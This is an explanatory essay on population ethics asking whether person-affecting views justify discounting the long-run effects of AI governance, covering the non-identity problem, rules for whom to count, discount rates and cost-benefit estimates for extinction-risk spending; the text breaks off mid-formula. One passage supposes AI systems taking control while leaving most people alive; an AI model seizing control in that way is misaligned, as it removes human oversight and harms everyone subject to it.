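# Can person-affecting ethics justify giving little weight to what AI governance does for future people?

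## The argument for discounting and the ideas it rests on

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting which people will be born and how many. Person-affecting views, a family of positions within it, hold that an outcome can be better, or an act called for, only if it is better for some particular person. AI governance is the body of laws, treaties and company rules that steer the development of artificial intelligence. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, extend the term to norms from firms, investors and non-governmental organisations.

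Supporters of strict governance often appeal to the people of later centuries. Those people do not exist yet, and the measures themselves will partly settle who they turn out to be. A defender of a person-affecting view can therefore argue for discounting the long-run effects, that is, for giving a benefit to a future person less weight than an equal benefit to someone alive now:

1. AI governance changes which people will exist and how many.
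2. A benefit counts only if it makes some particular person better off.
3. Coming into existence does not make a person better off than never existing would have.
4. So most of the future people whom governance affects receive no benefit that counts.
5. So governance deserves only the weight that its effects on people now alive give it.

People who use the argument often leave premise 3 unstated, but step 4 does not follow without it. If existence were a benefit, a policy that brought a happy person into the world would make that person better off.

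Premise 1 rests on biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, changing the timing of a conception by even a split second would very probably bring a different sperm cell to the egg, and so produce a different child. A policy that affects jobs, incomes or where people live changes the timing of a great many conceptions. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, adds that these changes spread without fading, so our choice eventually determines which of two quite different sets of people will live in the further future. This creates the "non-identity problem", the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that gives future people worse lives when they would not have existed had we chosen otherwise. Policies can also change how many people exist. Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*,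 points out that even ordinary safety measures enlarge the population, because the young people they save go on to have children.

Parfit rejects premise 2 but grants that it is not obviously mistaken, since it is natural to wonder how an outcome could be bad without being bad for somebody. He imagines everyone choosing a treatment that gives them a thousand years of life but leaves them unable to have children. Human history ends when the last of these people die, and nobody is worse off. Anyone who accepts premises 2 and 3 has to say that nothing has gone wrong. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024) gives the usual case for premise 3. If existing were better for someone than not existing, then not existing would be worse for that person, but if they did not exist, there would be nobody for it to be worse for.

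Public bodies already reason in roughly this way. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence measures the benefit of extending a patient's life in quality-adjusted life years, but when it assessed fertility treatment, it gave no value, positive or negative, to the children the treatment creates. Broome finds the same omission throughout cost-benefit analysis and thinks it is a mistake. He traces it to an intuition that Jan Narveson summed up in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

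This argument does not discount by date, which would mean counting later people for less simply because they live later. Broome reports a strong consensus against that practice, and a person-affecting view does not need it. A woman born in 2400 would count in full if she were going to exist whatever we did. Conclusion 5 nonetheless depends on a date, because it refers to people *now alive*, while step 4 also allows for people not yet born who will exist whatever we do. This slip is common. Bostrom (2026), for example, defines the person-affecting perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a concern with existing people. (In what is evidently his own reply to a critic under the paper's online posting, he seems to treat this perspective as one component of a sounder view and not to endorse it all things considered.) Broome's objection to values that shift with the date applies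 to conclusion 5 as it stands. A government that counts only the living will, in five years, also count the children born in the meantime. It may therefore foresee today that it will then be right to condemn a policy it is now right to adopt.

### Welfare and lives worth living

Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what makes her life useful or admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out theories that identify welfare with pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of objective goods. The discounting argument works the same way on any of these theories, but it needs a scale for measuring welfare. In *Population axiology*, Greaves assigns each person a lifetime level of well-being and assumes that we can compare the sizes of differences, so that a rise from 60 to 80 is twice a rise from 60 to 70. Zero on this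 scale is usually the threshold at which a life becomes worth living, and a life of terrible and unending agony falls below it.

Many people would say such a life is worse for the person than no life at all, so anyone who accepts premise 3 has to be careful. If existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, then creating a miserable person is worse for nobody, and the argument excuses that too. If existing can be worse but never better, the defender has to explain why. This is the puzzle behind the procreation asymmetry (the claim that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones). In either case, we can still define the zero point without comparing the life to nonexistence, as EJT does by speaking of lives that are good overall or bad overall.

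Impersonal views reject premise 2, holding that an outcome can be better without being better for any particular person, for instance because it contains more good lives. The simplest, totalism, ranks outcomes by total welfare. An impersonal view need not favor larger populations, though. Averagism ranks outcomes by average welfare alone, so adding people whose lives are well worth living can make an outcome worse.

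### Better and required

Premise 2 could mean that a benefit helps to make one outcome *better* than another, or that it helps to make an act morally *required*. Parfit states a separate principle for each reading. One says that no outcome can be worse if it would be worse for no one, and the other that no act can be wrong if it would be worse for no one. The philosopher David Boonin, as Parfit presents him, accepts the principle about wrong acts and rejects the one about worse outcomes. Boonin considers a risky energy policy that will kill tens of thousands of people in five hundred years, none of whom would otherwise have existed. He grants that the policy makes things go much worse but denies, with some discomfort, that choosing it is wrong. He compares the case to keeping a small sum that would have saved a distant child's life. Most of us think it would be better to give the money, but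 not that keeping it is wrong.

This difference matters for policy. If only the principle about wrong acts is true, a legislature may ignore what its laws do for later people, but it would not be wrong to care about them, and an adviser who ranks laws by how good their results are must still count those effects. Conclusion 5 is a stronger claim, about how much weight governance *deserves*, so it needs the principle about better and worse outcomes, which is harder to defend in Boonin's energy case.

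Parfit replies to Boonin that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could instead do something that would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. This principle alone resolves little about AI, because nearly every serious AI law burdens someone now alive.

### Four things a governance measure can do

Measures that lower extinction risk (the probability that humanity dies out, here chiefly because of advanced AI) benefit both people now alive, who keep their lives, and later people, who come to exist. Premises 2 and 3 cancel only the benefit to later people. One such proposal comes from Bostrom's 2026 model, which under many settings favours moving fast to general AI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so that safety work can make a catastrophe less likely.

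Other measures delay the technology. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom mentions at the start of his paper, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. They want the ban because they expect the technology to kill everyone, so in practice proposals for delay are usually also about extinction risk. The two are still worth separating, because delay is itself a loss to people now alive who would have gained from AI's medical and economic benefits, and the argument for discounting future people does not discount that loss.

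A measure can also improve the lives of future people, whoever they are. Bostrom and colleagues suggested in 2020 that anyone who wants to create a new digital mind might first have to set aside enough money to guarantee it an adequate quality of life. The discounting argument applies most strongly to measures like this, because those who live in the better conditions will mostly not be the same people who would have lived in the worse ones.

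Finally, a measure can prevent miserable lives. Bostrom and colleagues ask that policy avoid or minimise the mistreatment of sentient digital minds, which might be cheap to produce in vast numbers and unable to show distress in ways people would notice. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how far AI researchers and the public agree with statements about what governments and developers should do if AI systems have subjective experience. The person-affecting theorist will find it hard to discount miserable lives, because hardly anyone wants a theory on which they do not matter.

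### The licensing example

An invented case with invented numbers lets us compare the views on the same facts. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require a licence to build advanced AI. Welfare is measured on a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living and 100 is an excellent one.

| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | On the present schedule | Five years later |
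| Extinction risk | 20% | About 12% |
| Average welfare of later generations, if humanity survives | 60 | 80 |

Suppose also that the law never causes extinction. Then in about 12% of cases, humanity dies out whether or not the law passes. In 8%, humanity survives only because of the law, so later generations, living at level 80, owe their existence to it. In the other 80%, humanity survives either way, and the law replaces generations living at level 60 with largely different ones living at level 80.

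Applied strictly, the discounting argument excludes nearly all of this. The extra generations in the 8% of cases don't count as gaining anything, because on this view existence is not a benefit. Apart from some of the earliest, the happier generations in the 80% are different people from those who would have lived at 60, so hardly anyone gains the twenty points. That leaves the law's effects on unborn people who will exist either way and on people now alive, whose risk of dying in a catastrophe falls by eight percentage points but who wait five years longer for whatever advanced AI would have given them.

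### Zero weight and reduced weight

"Weigh lightly" can mean two things. On the zero-weight reading, benefits that make no particular person better off count for nothing. Premises 2 and 3, as written, support this reading. On the reduced-weight reading, such benefits count for something, but for less than an equal gain to a person who will exist either way. Parfit calls views of the second kind Two-Tier Views and says many people hold one. His own No Difference View gives these benefits full weight.

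Giving future people a small weight can lead to a very different result from giving them none. If we count only the 80% of cases in which humanity survives either way, the expected improvement is 80% of 20 points, or 16 points, for each place in a later generation. At one-tenth weight, a later generation as large as the present population counts as much as 1.6 points for every person now alive. Fifty such generations count as much as 80 points for every person now alive, which is an entire life at the level the law secures. With a weight of zero, the total stays at zero however long humanity lasts. Anyone who wants the future to matter only a little therefore has to defend a weight of zero, a weight that shrinks as the number of future people grows, or the claim that few people will follow us.

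A theorist can also combine the readings, giving reduced weight to raising later generations' quality of life and no weight to whether there are later generations. The law would then get some credit for the 80% of cases, but for the 8% it would get credit only for the survival of people now alive.

Critics challenge different parts of the argument. Some accept every premise but argue that strong reasons to care about AI governance remain, since people now alive have a great deal at stake in whether advanced AI kills them. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry amend premise 3 so that a miserable existence can count against creating someone, which restores weight only to preventing such lives. Another reply, from the ethics of having children, concerns premise 2 in its "required" form. Much of that premise's appeal comes from the thought that no couple is obliged to have a child, and it is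 a further question whether the same reasoning applies to a state making decisions about extinction.

Two kinds of view challenge premise 2 in its "better" form. Wide person-affecting views are still concerned with persons, but on these views creating a less happy person instead of a happier one counts against a choice, so the twenty-point improvement matters again even though no individual receives it. Impersonal views drop the premise altogether, and those that value additional good lives count the extra generations too. Broome objects to the inference to conclusion 5. He argues that even if adding a person is neither better nor worse, it does not follow that a policymaker may leave added people out of the sum, because a change that is neutral in this sense can cancel the good or harm that the same policy does to everybody else.

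## How AI policy changes who will exist, and whom the view then counts

Within a year, the licensing law would begin to change who is born, even though none of its clauses mention children. Suppose an AI system would have taken over most of an accountant's work, but the law delays it by five years. She therefore keeps working late, and she and her husband conceive a child in March instead of February. Their daughter, born in December, grew from a different sperm and egg than the child they would have had in November, so she is a different person, and the other child never exists.

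Most of the people who have different children as a result need have no connection to AI, because the law also affects their pay, working hours and the prices they face. Each change then leads to others. The accountant's daughter grows up and marries a man who would otherwise have married another woman. His children and that woman's children are different people from those the two would have had together. Broome expects everyone in the world to be a different person "within just a few generations" from those who would otherwise have lived.

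### The depletion case

In Parfit's best-known illustration of the non-identity problem, a community can either deplete or conserve its natural resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life is slightly higher for some time than it would have been under conservation, then much lower for many centuries, though people's lives are still worth living. By the time the quality of life falls, everyone alive exists only because the community chose depletion, so none of them can truthfully complain that depletion made them worse off. Most of us still think there is a strong objection to depletion, but premise 2 makes it hard to say what that objection is.

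Parfit did not want the puzzle to change what governments do. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a 1983 passage in which he asks whether we should keep talking as if such policies were against the interests of later people, even though they are not. He did not want anyone to conclude that remote effects matter less, and he "would be tempted to suppress the argument".

Rejecting the licensing law resembles choosing depletion. People now alive get advanced AI sooner, and the later generations who live at a welfare level of 60 cannot complain, because they would not have existed under the law. Some philosophers answer that the choice violates later people's rights, and others adopt a wide view. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that both narrow and wide views face problems.

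### How policy changes numbers

Parfit's puzzle arises even if the same number of people will live whatever the community does. Real policies usually change the number too. Broome measures this change by the "timeless population", meaning everyone who ever lives.

Extinction has by far the largest effect on who will exist. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines Earth supporting ten billion people a century for a billion years, or a hundred quadrillion lives in total. If humanity dies out a century from now, almost none of those people will exist. In the licensing example, the law makes this difference in the 8% of cases in which nothing else prevents extinction.

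AI policy can also change who will exist in a more ordinary way, by affecting fertility. Broome mentions taxes and housing policy, which affect whether and when people have children. An AI law that changes wages or job security would do the same. It is hard to guess whether such a law would raise or lower the birth rate, but the discounting argument works either way.

If advanced AI brings medicine that lets people live to 120, more people will be alive at any one date, but the medicine does not by itself add anyone to the timeless population. Broome objects to the common practice of evaluating welfare at each date and then adding up the results, because it gives extending someone's life the same value as creating a new person who enjoys those same years. A person-affecting theorist has to distinguish the two, because the patient who lives longer gains something, while the new person, on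 premise 3, does not.

Digital minds, if they can have welfare at all, could change the number of beings with welfare much faster than human births do. A company might start a million of them in an afternoon if it has a licence, and none if it does not. The test of sperm and egg does not apply to digital minds, so a theorist needs another account of identity to tell which of them will exist whatever the policy. That account must settle whether an updated model is the same individual as its predecessor, and whether two running copies of one program are one individual or two. Until we can answer such questions, we cannot say which of these minds a law benefits and which it creates.

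### Four rules for whom to count

When a law changes who will exist, a person-affecting theorist needs a rule for whose welfare to weigh. Thornley classifies the views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare does not matter in the same way as everyone else's. Philosophers do not always keep to one rule, and Thornley finds David Heyd's work presentist in some places, necessitarian in others and actualist in others. It is also unsettled how these views should handle risk, so the verdicts below are based on the simplest approach, comparing what happens with and without the law in each of the 12%, 8% and 80% of cases.

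*Presentism* counts people alive now and treats all future people as extra. A presentist therefore judges the licensing law by whether living people gain more from the lower risk than they lose from the delay. But presentism also excludes future people whose existence is already settled. Suppose a clinic will implant a frozen embryo ten years from now, on the same day whether or not the law passes. The woman who grows from it will exist either way, and the law may determine whether she reaches old age, yet a presentist gives her no weight today. After her birth she counts in full, which produces the foreseeable reversals Broome objects to.

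*Actualism* counts everyone who does or ever will exist, so it includes future people and leaves out only those who never live. But who will exist depends on the legislature's vote. Suppose an actualist adds up the welfare of actual people, assigning each of them zero in any outcome where they would not exist. If the legislature passes the law and humanity survives, later generations live at 80 and would not have existed without the law, so their welfare supports having passed it. If the legislature rejects the law, the generations who then exist live at 60 and would not have existed under the law, so their welfare supports having rejected it. If their welfare outweighs everything else, whatever the legislature does will turn out to have been right. If their lives were miserable instead, either choice would turn out to have been wrong.

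Thornley remarks that a requirement of this kind lacks its usual force while we are still deciding what to do. An adviser who asks before the vote whether to support the law learns only that the answer depends on the vote. Actualists can avoid this circularity by keeping premise 3 and denying that the law makes the later generations better off than never existing. But then, as long as those generations have good lives, counting them no longer adds anything to the case for the law.

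*Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose, including the woman from the frozen embryo. On this view, the law's benefits are these people's survival in the 8% of cases and whatever they gain from the better conditions it brings in the 80%, minus what they lose from the delay. More distant generations are given no weight.

The best-known difficulty here concerns miserable lives. Thornley describes Nikita, who makes people who exist anyway slightly worse off and thereby prevents the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If the welfare of contingent people never matters, good or bad, she acts wrongly, which few of us can believe. Many theorists therefore adopt the procreation asymmetry, which counts contingent people's lives only when they are bad.

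Necessitarianism also has the odd result that adding a third option can change who counts in a comparison of the first two. Suppose the legislature also considers a complete ban on advanced AI. Some children would exist both with and without licensing but not under a ban. Because their existence now depends on which option the legislature chooses, necessitarianism stops counting them even when comparing licensing with no law, although nothing about those two options has changed. Comparativism, another view on Thornley's list, avoids this by comparing options two at a time and counting the people who exist on both. It then needs a further rule to say which of three or more options is permissible.

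On *harm-minimisation* views, a person's harm is the amount by which her welfare falls short of the highest level she could have had, and she suffers no harm in an outcome where she does not exist. Rejecting the licensing law harms the living people who die in the 8% of cases, while passing it harms those who lose by the delay. On these views, the legislature should choose whichever does less harm. The generations whose welfare is 60 suffer no harm from the law's rejection, because no available option would have given *them* 80. These views therefore do not solve the problem raised by the depletion case, unless they adopt a wide rule for matching people across outcomes.

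These views also make it strangely risky to create anyone. Suppose a couple can have no child, have a daughter with a welfare of 80, or have the same daughter with a welfare of 90 by lowering their own by 20. Having her at 80 harms her by 10, because she could have had 90. Having her at 90 harms the couple by 20, and having no child harms nobody. Under a rule that only minimises harm, they should have no child, even though the daughter would have had an excellent life at 80 without making her parents worse off. The same reasoning counts against any future for humanity that we could have made better for the people in it.

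### How quickly the people who exist either way disappear

Presentism and necessitarianism both imply that effects on welfare count for less the later they occur. Their weight falls faster when one set of people replaces another more quickly. A simplified population can illustrate this decline.

Assume that the population is steady and that everyone lives to exactly 80, so each year of age contains one eightieth of the people. Thirty years after the law passes, everyone aged 30 or more was already alive when it passed, which is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Assume also that the law changes the identities of newborns gradually. Of the babies born five years after it passes, half would have been born anyway, as would a quarter of those born after ten years, an eighth of those born after fifteen, and so on. Over all later years, about 7.2 years' worth of births (5 divided by the natural logarithm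 of 2) are of people who would have been born anyway. They make up 9% of the population while all of them are alive.

The last column of the table shows the weight a benefit would have if that weight fell by a constant 1.5% a year. According to Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the economist William Nordhaus uses this figure as his rate of "pure time preference", the rate at which an analyst gives less weight to people's welfare the further in the future they live.

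| Years after the law passes | Share alive when it passed | Share who exist either way | Weight at a constant 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62.5% | 71% | 64% |
| 60 | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

These shares apply to the 80% of cases in which humanity survives either way, and they rest on round-number assumptions. A growing population would lower them because it contains more young people. Longer lives would raise them, and if people now alive lived for centuries, the whole curve would stretch over a longer period. The five-year halving time is a guess, and probably too long, because very small changes can alter which sperm reaches an egg. If identities changed for everyone not yet conceived when the law passed, the third column would be less than one percentage point above the second. If they changed half as fast as I assumed, the third column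 would be 78%, 43% and 4.5% for the first three dates.

No constant annual discount rate fits the necessitarian's curve. After the first few years, the share of the population who would exist either way falls by about 1.25 percentage points a year, reaching 9% in year 80. It then halves every five years. For almost half a century, the necessitarian gives future welfare more weight than it would get under Nordhaus's rate, and afterwards much less. The average annual rate needed to match the curve is 1.1% over 30 years, 1.8% over 60 and 5.3% over 100.

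The licensing law's expected improvement was 16 points for each place in a later generation. If everyone alive at a given date received it, a necessitarian would credit the law with about 11 points per person in year 30, 5 in year 60 and 0.1 in year 100. An actualist's credit would not decline this way, because everyone who will exist counts in full, however late they live.

The curve is also only an average over people who each count either fully or not at all. In year 60, a treatment for 70-year-olds keeps its full weight because all its patients were alive when the law passed, while a treatment for newborns has almost none. The curve's shape depends on the law. A more disruptive law replaces one set of people with another more quickly, so its later harms count for less. This is an uncomfortable implication for a legislature choosing between a cautious law and a reckless one.

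### Purves's argument for discounting later costs

In 2016 the philosopher Duncan Purves used this replacement of people to defend a form of discounting. Lloyd (2021) summarises the argument in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*. The longer after a policy someone lives, the more likely she is to owe her existence to it. If her life is worth living, she has some reason to be glad the government adopted the policy, even though it imposed costs on her. So the government may give those costs less weight the later they fall. Purves restricts the argument to policies that affect who will exist and cause nobody to have a life not worth living.

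This is more modest than the discounting argument, since it concerns later burdens and doesn't directly address whether later benefits count. It also applies to both outcomes of the vote. Passing the licensing law may impose burdens on people in 2150, perhaps because some line of medical research started late, and most of those people will exist because the law passed. Rejecting it leaves the people of 2150 at 60, and most of them will exist because it was rejected. A legislator who discounts the burdens of only one option has misapplied the argument.

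The weak step is the move from people having reason to be glad of a choice to giving them less weight. Suppose a relief agency must put a refugee camp on one of two sites, one of which has smoky air. Couples will meet and have children at either site. Children conceived at the smoky site will have damaged lungs, but they will also have some reason to be glad that the agency chose it, because they would not otherwise have existed. The agency still seems to have a strong reason to choose the clean site, and that reason does not seem to weaken as a larger share of the children owe their existence to the choice. Anyone who agrees will reject Purves's discount for the same reason that they object to depletion.

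### Discounting by date

As Lloyd observes, Purves uses time as a proxy for how far a policy is likely to have influenced people's identities. He does not claim that lateness matters in itself. Parfit distrusts such proxies. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, he considers the practice of reducing all future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 5%, an effect next year counts more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years. Parfit thinks that timing alone is morally neutral. Remoteness in time correlates only roughly with facts that do matter, so he wants us to drop the rate and weigh those facts directly.

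Parfit rejects several arguments for a discount rate. Predictions about the distant future are more often false, but that is a reason to discount predictions for being doubtful, and some predictions become *more* likely to come true as the period lengthens. If our successors will be richer, an extra sum of money may do them less good, but this doesn't apply to any successors who turn out poorer. Money that arrives early can earn a return, but the enjoyment of countryside cannot, so a proposed airport that would destroy countryside should not look better because many of the losses come late. Others fear that without a discount rate the present generation would have to make unlimited sacrifices. Parfit replies that we should then limit the sacrifices. A discount rate might favour preventing a minor catastrophe soon over a major one later, even if both required the same sacrifice from us, and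 the worry about sacrifice does not support that choice.

Someone who discounts because of the non-identity problem can accept nearly all of this. Officials should not turn the table's third column into a percentage that they apply to everything, because it gives the wrong answer for the 70-year-olds and for the newborns. The theorist cares about whether a person will exist either way, and she can ask that directly. Parfit needs the depletion case to show that she is wrong to care about it, because his objection to proxies does not show this.

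Broome reports a further argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote with Parfit on this subject in 1992. Two worlds contain exactly the same people, each equally well off in both, and differ only in that one person, who came from a frozen embryo, lives later in one of them. If we discount by date, the world where she lives later is worse, although it is worse for nobody. Broome doubts that this will persuade people who favour discounting, since they can allow an exception in such an odd case. But it ought to persuade defenders of the person-affecting view. They cannot discount by date, because under Premise 2 one world cannot be better than another if it is better for no one.

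Hardly any philosophers defend discounting by date as such, but Lloyd does. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of those he has asked would save the 5,000. He also cites a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which the median respondent ranked a programme that saves 100 lives this year equal to one that saves 324 lives a century from now, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. In the same survey, however, 64% thought a death from pollution in a hundred years as bad as one next year, and Lloyd warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study. Even he thinks that, on any plausible discount, the weight given to future lives must level off above zero. The necessitarian's curve falls to zero, so its defenders cannot appeal to Lloyd's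 cases to justify giving future lives no weight.

### Discounting by kinship

We could also care less about later people because they are more distantly related to us, without thinking that lateness itself matters. Most of us think that parents may favour their own children. We may also favour our grandchildren, though somewhat less, and the case for favouring descendants weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". It does not imply that later people have lower moral status, just as a man who cares most about his wife does not thereby think that she has higher status than other women.

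Parfit accepted some of this idea, but he thought that the discount should level off, since it is hard to see why effects on the fifth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixth. Mogensen agrees, and explains that kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. As kinship fades, the addition shrinks until only the concern we owe a stranger remains, so we should never count a remote descendant for less than a stranger alive today. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would be acceptable only if we also valued a gain to one of ourselves above an equal gain to 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen regards as too much clan loyalty.

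Parfit also thought that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, because it seems much worse to turn a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto someone else's. He adds that Parfit's exception for grave harm may cover few cases anyway. A few centuries after a far-reaching choice, perhaps no one it affects would have existed without it, and on some accounts it then cannot have harmed them. Mogensen still thinks it would be absurd to be indifferent to their welfare.

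A kinship discount that levels off makes later governments disagree with earlier ones in predictable ways, and Broome considers such predictable reversals irrational. Mogensen replies that a society is not one person. Its members change, and we should not expect the new ones, who have other relatives, to share the priorities of people who have died. This reply is persuasive over a century, but less so against Broome's own example, in which a government reverses itself between 2020 and 2023 with nearly the same citizens.

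Kinship and non-identity both favour nearer generations, but kinship gives extra weight to contingent descendants, while necessitarianism gives them no weight. The accountant's December daughter is as much her child as the November daughter would have been, and a great-grandchild who exists only because of the licensing law is still a great-grandchild.

The case for discounting also depends on who is doing it. If one country passes the licensing law, kinship gives its citizens a reason to favour their own descendants. It gives them no reason to favour foreigners alive now over foreigners of the next century, because they are no more closely related to the first group than to most of the second. Mogensen thinks this limit largely disappears when the world acts together, as it might on climate change. He imagines two mothers whose children are drowning alongside a stranger to them both, where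 the mothers can jointly rescue two of the three. Together they have most reason to save their two children, although neither mother alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Living humanity as a whole might likewise have a shared reason to put the next generation first and later ones after it. This argument would fit an international treaty on AI better than a national law. Mogensen leaves open whether "the world community" means all living people or a collection of states.

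## What lowering extinction risk is worth to people now alive

Suppose the discounter is right so far, and only people now alive count. Suppose too that a government can lower extinction risk by spending money, for instance on safety research, without delaying the technology. Extinction would still kill about 8.2 billion living people, so lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million of them in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). If each would otherwise have lost 40 years, that is about 330 million years of life.

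Such a measure lowers every living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which adds about two weeks to her life expectancy. This seems to benefit each person, as premise 2 requires, even though the measure saves nobody in 999 cases out of 1,000. People buy smoke alarms for small reductions in risk, and we don't usually say that an alarm did its owner no good because her house never caught fire. The licensing law would lower the risk by eight percentage points, eighty times as much, but it would also delay the technology.

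### A cost-benefit test for one country

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on road safety and clean air. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to global catastrophes in the case of the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so it need not cause extinction. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The total risk is therefore about 17% for the century, or about 1.85% for each decade. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the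 chance of dying in a car accident.

Ord's 10% for AI is his estimate of the probability that AI causes humanity to lose its long-term potential. That could happen without five billion deaths, for example if AI systems took control and left most people alive. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore use a somewhat lower figure, although living under such a regime could also be a serious loss.

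Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years. Nearly all of this would go towards pandemics, and at most $10 billion towards AI. They expect the programme to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This number is a judgment rather than a derivation. They ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds consistent with our evidence about our own, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

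The value of a statistical life is used to compare lives with dollars. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and the low end of its range is about $7 million.

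Shulman and Thornley start with the low figure. A cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit is worth $646 billion, well above the cost. Americans already alive account for about 80% of the years of life saved, so a presentist can count $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the programme's effect. With that estimate, the $11.8 million figure and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

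The usual case for the 7% discount rate is partly that people prefer benefits sooner, but defenders of a person-affecting view cannot discount a benefit just because it comes later. They can still discount because the government could have invested the money elsewhere, but they should probably use a lower rate, which would make the programme look better.

The calculation also leaves out most of the people who benefit. Only about one living person in 25 is American, and a person-affecting view gives no reason to count only Americans. If the whole programme did no more than lower extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would cost about $1,200 for each year of life it saved worldwide. Shulman and Thornley report that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in full health. A single government may still refuse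 to pay for benefits that go mostly to foreigners, so Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost in such cases. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same amount would be too expensive for the United States on the cautious assumptions, but a coalition could afford it.

### How small the effect could be

The conclusion is sensitive to the guess that the programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans now alive are worth less than the programme's $400 billion cost if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.077 points. A reduction of 0.01 points would be worth only about $52 billion to them, or about $130 billion with the higher value of life and the 3% discount rate. The initial risk matters in this calculation only because it limits how much risk a programme can remove. If the risk for the decade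 were 0.05%, even a programme that eliminated it would fail the cautious version of the test.

Pandemic spending has a separate justification. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that, so we can consider the AI spending on its own. At $10 billion, it would be worth its cost to living Americans if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 50,000. That is a very small reduction, though nobody has shown that a given research grant lowers the risk enough to justify its cost.

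### Where concern for future people adds spending

Shulman and Thornley write for longtermists, people who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. They argue that even longtermists should ask governments to follow cost-benefit analysis. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, morally, could justify extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, a policy no democracy would keep for long.

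They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because one safeguard often makes another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's future. The combined risk is 1%. Halving either probability lowers that risk by half a percentage point, but if a government has already halved one, halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point. The measures that save living people most cheaply are often also among the best at preventing extinction, so they leave less risk for more extreme measures to reduce.

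The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges. A refuge might let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. It would do almost nothing for the billions outside, so it has little value in a calculation that counts only lives saved in the near term. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

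A presentist can accept this because the government is then benefiting living citizens by helping them uphold a moral commitment. But the refuge's value depends on how many citizens care, which can change. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey that asked whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity. The share who said yes rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today.

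### Jones's estimate as a share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should spend on this risk if it gives future generations no weight. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending removes the risk.

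His model has one representative person who divides her income, y, between consumption and an amount, x, that she spends on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of some years, there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies. She chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

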